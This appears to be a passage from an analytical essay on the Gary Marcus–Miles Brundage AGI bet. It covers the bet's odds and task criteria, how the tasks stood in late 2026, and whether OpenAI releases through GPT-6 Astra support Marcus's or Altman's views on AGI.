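A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the bet, with broad discretion and several months if needed. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though the terms permit some tailoring to each task. The post suggests a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The judges are to consider whether a task is technically feasible within roughly those limits, which helps Brundage because a task can count even if nobody has attempted it.

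Some readers who commented on Marcus and Brundage's post thought the criteria too loose. One objected that they don't address repeatability, so a single lucky legal brief might pass. Another pointed out that some programs, such as compilers, are far harder to write than others, and that 10,000 lines in one language can express much more than in another. Only the proofs have a numerical standard for success. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the bettors required success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and limited these to proofs that build on results that are in formal libraries or take only a little extra reading.

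### What the odds reveal

Let *p* be the probability that Brundage wins. His average gain is $2,000 × *p* and his average loss is $20,000 × (1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Brundage should therefore have been more than 91% confident, and the post says that the odds reflect his "strong confidence".

Readers can infer very little about Marcus's confidence from his acceptance. At these odds he comes out ahead on average whenever *p* is below 91%, so he could have accepted while thinking that Brundage would probably win. According to an update to the post, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. To put a number on his confidence, Marcus would have to offer someone long odds himself.

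The two men also pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. Being wrong won't cost either man any extra money, but the calculation still works if each of them cares about picking.

Brundage gave Marcus generous odds on demanding terms. He needs AI to manage at least eight of the ten tasks, so he loses if it fails the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel ones, even if it manages the other seven. If each task had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all ten would be about 11%, of exactly nine 27% and of exactly eight 30%, giving him a 68% chance of winning. He would need about 89% on every task to justify the odds he gave. The tasks aren't really independent, since one advance could help with several, but even if all ten succeeded or failed together, 80% on each would give him only an 80% chance of winning.

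In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning his bet with Marcus. If they were right, the bet would cost him about $16,000 on average.

### How the tasks stood in December 2026

Marcus's own count of the tasks AI has solved has stayed near zero. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he looked back on 2025 and wrote that no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any", and in September 2026 he put the number at "approximately zero". In December he told a technology summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026). His count is stricter than the bet because he counts what AI has already solved, while the judges will ask what it could do for about a million dollars.

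AI has made the most progress on the mathematical proofs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its model GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came in checkable form, and it is far longer than almost anything the judges could choose. The bet requires a test on 20 existing papers, which neither result provides, but it would be odd if systems that can do this failed it. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that in August 2026 Litt, whose concerns had led the bettors to soften the task, conceded a separate bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

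The evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The runs cost $26,000 and $19,000, well within the bet's limit. However, the bet covers "almost any new video game", which includes many games that are larger and faster than these puzzles.

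Length is no longer the main obstacle in programming. A researcher at METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler, programs that usually run to well over 10,000 lines. But the agents did this "not perfectly" and worked from very exact specifications. The bet requires bug-free code from a plain description, which few human programmers could promise either.

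The difficulty in writing biographies and legal briefs is avoiding fabrication. Marcus still listed "not make stuff up" among the things that people can usually do and machines struggle with, and the high guessing rates that Artificial Analysis found in some leading models support him. But those tests measure recall, and a system writing a brief could look up every case it cites. It could easily check that each case exists, though checking that the case supports the argument is harder.

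Evidence on films and novels is thinner. In January 2025 Metaculus showed a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, but that is only a forecast. Success with films is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about what is funny and what an ending means. Marcus said in a comment under his post with Brundage that he would accept "hard to say" followed by the considerations on each side if a film was deliberately ambiguous.

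AI has apparently not yet written a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, since either would have been front-page news. If it does neither, Brundage must win all eight of the other tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. The Navier–Stokes solution may be his best candidate for that discovery, because one of OpenAI's internal models generated it, while a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann proof for months. But there is no Nobel prize in mathematics, and the judges might decide that a proof is not a scientific discovery or does not shift a paradigm.

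Even narrower questions can be hard to settle. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By August the author thought the forecast was plainly wrong, but on a closer look found the matter "a bit more ambiguous". With a year to go, Marcus looks like the favourite, but the individual tasks look much closer than his count of zero suggests.

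### Whether Marcus moved the goalposts

Marcus's task lists are partial evidence against the common accusation that he moves the goalposts by setting a harder test whenever AI passes the last one. All ten tasks in the Brundage bet come from his earlier lists: four from the 2022 offer and six from a list of 14 that he published in April 2024. He and Brundage also removed the physical tasks, including cooking, driving, cleaning houses and babysitting, so Brundage can win without better robots.

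However, the standard for AGI did rise. The 2022 bet required AI to complete three of five tasks, none at a prize-winning level. The Brundage bet requires eight of ten, including at least one at that level. The film task also became harder because AI must now know when to laugh. Metaculus forecasts reflect the difference, with a 96% chance that AI completes at least three of the 2022 tasks but only a 17% chance that Brundage wins. The Brundage bet ends two years sooner, which explains some of that gap but probably not most of it.

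Marcus had a good reason to add the prize-level tasks in April 2024, because Musk was then predicting AI smarter than any human. That reason no longer applied in December, when Marcus and Brundage were discussing AGI. One reader complained that those tasks were "verging on 'super' intelligence", which is fair, since most capable professionals will never write a Pulitzer-calibre book. But Brundage accepted the terms, and the two agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that fewer would rule it out. Brundage would lose the bet if a machine managed every task except the three prize-level ones, though many people would call that machine AGI.

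Alexander thought Brundage had made the bet too easy for Marcus. In a January 2025 post, reproduced in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Miles Brundage*, he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall short of the Pulitzer, letting Marcus claim victory over the optimists. Brundage would win with one such discovery if AI also succeeded at all seven easier tasks, so Alexander's scenario requires it to fail at least one of them. After the mathematical results of 2026, that scenario looks quite realistic.

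### The challenge to Greg Brockman

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Marcus promised "a challenge to Greg Brockman's claims" the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

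Marcus's challenge is a single remark that it "would be great to see" whether Astra could make progress on any of the ten tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them. He named no stake, deadline or judge, and did not say how much progress would be enough. Astra had arguably already made progress on the video-game task, given its ARC-AGI-3 results, which Marcus reproduced at the top of the same post.

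Brockman's claim was no easier to test. AGI Society observed that neither he nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had declared that "AGI has arrived", gave a definition or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra with tests that others had proposed, including Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks.

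## Whether later models count against Altman's claims

The bet with Brundage runs until the end of 2027, but OpenAI has released several major models since "Reflections", and Marcus has judged most of them soon after launch. A disappointing model counts against Altman only if Altman's view made that result less likely than Marcus's view did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of disappointing people if Altman's view was right and 80% if Marcus's was. Someone who began at even odds would multiply the odds on Marcus's view by 80/50, or 1.6, which raises its probability to only about 62%. The shift is small because companies release disappointing products for many reasons that have little to do with how close AGI is, such as a rushed launch or a shortage of chips.

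### GPT-4.5

Altman promised little for GPT-4.5, which came out on 27 February 2025. Marcus pointed out in *Hot take* that Altman's announcement dwelt on the cost of very large models and left out AGI. Marcus called the model "mostly a nothing burger" and said he had been right about pure scaling. Fortune (2025) also saw no clear leap across the board. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that GPT-4.5 solved 32.6% of the software engineering tasks in SWE-Lancer Diamond, compared with 23.3% for the older GPT-4o and about 48% for deep research, an OpenAI tool that works through many steps.

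These results support Marcus's narrower claim, since a very large and expensive model gained nine points while a multi-step system gained about 25. But in "Reflections" Altman had already placed OpenAI's hopes in reasoning models. The results were therefore about as likely on his view as on Marcus's, so they are weak evidence about who is right on AGI.

### GPT-5

Altman promised much more for GPT-5. At the launch on 7 August 2025, he said that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", and OpenAI called it "a significant step along the path to AGI" (quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*).

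Two days later, in *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He reported that it still broke the rules of chess, muddled the parts of objects in pictures, and did worse than Grok 4 on one reasoning benchmark. More than 4,000 users soon signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, according to Newport in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported that Altman admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch.

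Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and that it got several of his first questions right, failing only when he tried images. He also said that the prediction he had got "most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable. This mistake matters more than he seems to think, because a name is a marketing decision. OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5" four months earlier, or kept the name for a stronger model later, without changing the technology.

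In his New York Times essay of 3 September, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus (2025) went further and wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He added that Grok 4 had received 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. As with his Grok 3 example, though, a moderate gain is roughly what Altman's logarithmic rule predicts.

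The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had botched the launch but that GPT-5 was on trend. It was a small improvement on o3 and a very large one on the original GPT-4. Users had seen only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so this time the improvement reached them more gradually. He also objected that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to run cheaply and had very probably made it smaller than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5's performance isn't evidence that making models bigger has stopped working.

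Marcus replied that he was comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, and that GPT-5 was surely bigger. If OpenAI had not scaled it up, he added, that was even more reason to think scaling had reached diminishing returns. The second argument has some force, because OpenAI had bet heavily on scaling. But a company that serves hundreds of millions of people may also choose a smaller model to save money. And with both arguments available to Marcus, GPT-5's size could not have counted against him, whatever it was.

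Altman's description of GPT-5 as an expert in anything was wrong, because the model lost track of a simple chess problem. That failure is much weaker evidence about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Marcus himself told the forecaster Peter Wildeford that he might agree to AGI in eight to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2040, though four years seemed "awfully unlikely". That range overlaps by about five years with Altman's "few thousand days", though Altman was forecasting superintelligence, which is harder to achieve. A mediocre model in 2025 is therefore little help in deciding between the two forecasts.

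### Agents at work

Altman wrote in "Reflections" that agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Four days earlier, Marcus had predicted that people would hype agents endlessly that year but that agents would be "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

With five months of the year left, Marcus published *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025). He cited a Carnegie Mellon benchmark on which agents failed 70% of the time at some tasks, and a bookkeeping test in which their errors built up. His explanation is that a long task gives an unreliable system many chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it will complete 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time. But at 99% per step the figure rises to 82%, so optimists have some reason to hope that fairly small gains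 in reliability could make a useless agent useful.

In November 2025 he turned to adoption. Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, cited these figures, among others:

- An MIT study found that only 5% of companies were getting a return on generative AI.
- McKinsey found that two-thirds of companies were still running pilots.
- Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46% in June.
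- Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues found that 12.6% of working-age adults used it at work every day in August 2025, up from 12.1% a year before.

Most of these figures cover all generative AI, including chatbots, and don't measure what agents can do. Companies can also be slow to adopt a good tool because of legal worries or habit. But Altman's forecast was partly about companies' output, and adoption is relevant to that part because a tool that most companies are still trying out has probably not changed their output much.

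Other evidence from the time was mixed. Coacci (2025) described a business where an agent had cut project reviews from 20 days to two, with a person checking its work, but also reported an OpenAI co-founder's view that agents would need a decade to work properly. By January 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport was asking why the forecast had failed, in a piece headed *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

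Programming agents then improved a good deal. In April 2026 Marcus called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", according to a profile on the site Yespress. The same month Fortune ran his article "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)". In November he was still pointing to companies that had made extravagant claims about AI and then rehired people.

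Altman's forecast for 2025 looks wrong about companies' output. Whether agents joined the workforce is arguable, since some firms did use them under supervision. He wrote only that these things "may" happen, so the miss doesn't strictly refute him. But the agents' poor performance still counts modestly against his sense of timing, because useful agents in 2025 would have been more likely if AGI were a few years away. In programming he now looks early rather than wrong, and in other fields it is too soon to tell.

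### GPT-6 Astra

Axios reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics chips. At the briefing before the model's release on 3 September 2026, Brockman said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler writes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

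Shortly before, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while suggesting it was "sort of" here or "close, at least", Information Age reported. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman about the term but told the magazine that OpenAI still needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that is relevant to the video-game task in the Brundage bet. People can solve all the games, and the scoring compares how many actions an AI takes with how many people needed. Earlier models had barely scored, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

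Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, while OpenAI's version also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories.

Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admits that it repeated a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, Astra's score was still about eight times as high.

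ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows fair comparisons between companies. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do in a product built around it, but the improvement may not be specific to Astra. Strands Agents, which has an interest in the result because it makes its own harness, reported that its software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

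ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus likewise found Astra "pretty impressive" but denied that the scores proved AGI, and he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He stressed that all this was very tentative.

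He was more excited by Astra's notes. ARC Prize had found that Astra described each game in a compact, algebra-like shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he called it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build them.

Marcus may be only partly right. Astra's success fits his claim that capable systems need explicit models of the world. But before GPT-5 came out, he predicted in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5* that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with such models "at their very core". OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to know whether Astra has such an architecture. If it is an ordinary language model that learned during training to write useful symbols, then Marcus was right that AI needs explicit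 world models but wrong that it needs a new architecture to get them. He claimed vindication a little early, since he complained in the same post that he didn't know how the system worked.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). Early testers quoted in the same report hated it, and one called it basically unusable. Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. Marcus seems not to have commented on this model, though its reception fits what he expected of the first Astra. By then his criticism had turned to OpenAI's trustworthiness, in *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026), and to the industry's finances,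 where he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

### Whether Marcus's view can be tested

Marcus counted both GPT-5's failure and Astra's success in his favour. They can't both support the same claim, because if one result makes a claim more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely. In the invented example, a disappointing GPT-5 raised the probability of Marcus's view from 50% to 62%. A successful GPT-5 had a 50% chance if Altman was right and a 20% chance if Marcus was, so it would have lowered the probability of Marcus's view to about 29%.

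Marcus could reply that he claims both that language models alone will not reach AGI and that systems with symbolic world models will do better. A language model that does poorly supports the first claim, and a hybrid that does well supports the second. Counting both results in his favor is consistent as long as he says which systems are hybrids before he sees how well they do. He partly did this when he wrote in the New York Times, a year before Astra, that OpenAI appeared to be quietly combining the two traditions. But a remark that general would let him credit neurosymbolic AI with almost any success OpenAI had.

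The word "alone" causes a similar problem. In November 2025 Marcus noted that language models already relied on calculators and on programs that run code, and he took this as a sign that they were only part of the solution. If every added tool turns a language model into something else, his claim is almost certain to come true. We would also learn very little about OpenAI from it, because OpenAI adds such tools all the time.

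Marcus's predictions for GPT-5 show how hard it can be to prove him wrong. He took nearly every word from his December 2022 essay about GPT-4 and changed the name of the model. He predicted, among other things, that hallucinations would be common and that the model would make a "significant number" of stupid errors. A model that stopped hallucinating would have refuted him, but he gave no rates, so the same predictions could fit GPT-4 and a much better successor equally well.

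The consultancy Forrester makes a related complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which points out that Marcus had helped to develop a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. When Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus fairly objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Marcus would have given readers a firmer basis for debate if he had applied the definition he helped develop to Astra.

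Marcus's claim about language models also differs from the claim that OpenAI does not know how to build AGI, and only the latter contradicts "Reflections". Altman did not promise to use language models alone, and OpenAI can use any method, including Marcus's. If it built AGI with a neurosymbolic system, Marcus would be right about language models, but Altman could still be right about OpenAI. The disappointments of 2025 are therefore better evidence about pure scaling than about what OpenAI knows. Astra is some evidence for Altman's claim about OpenAI, and it would be stronger evidence if the model proved as dependable in ordinary work as it is in ARC Prize's games.
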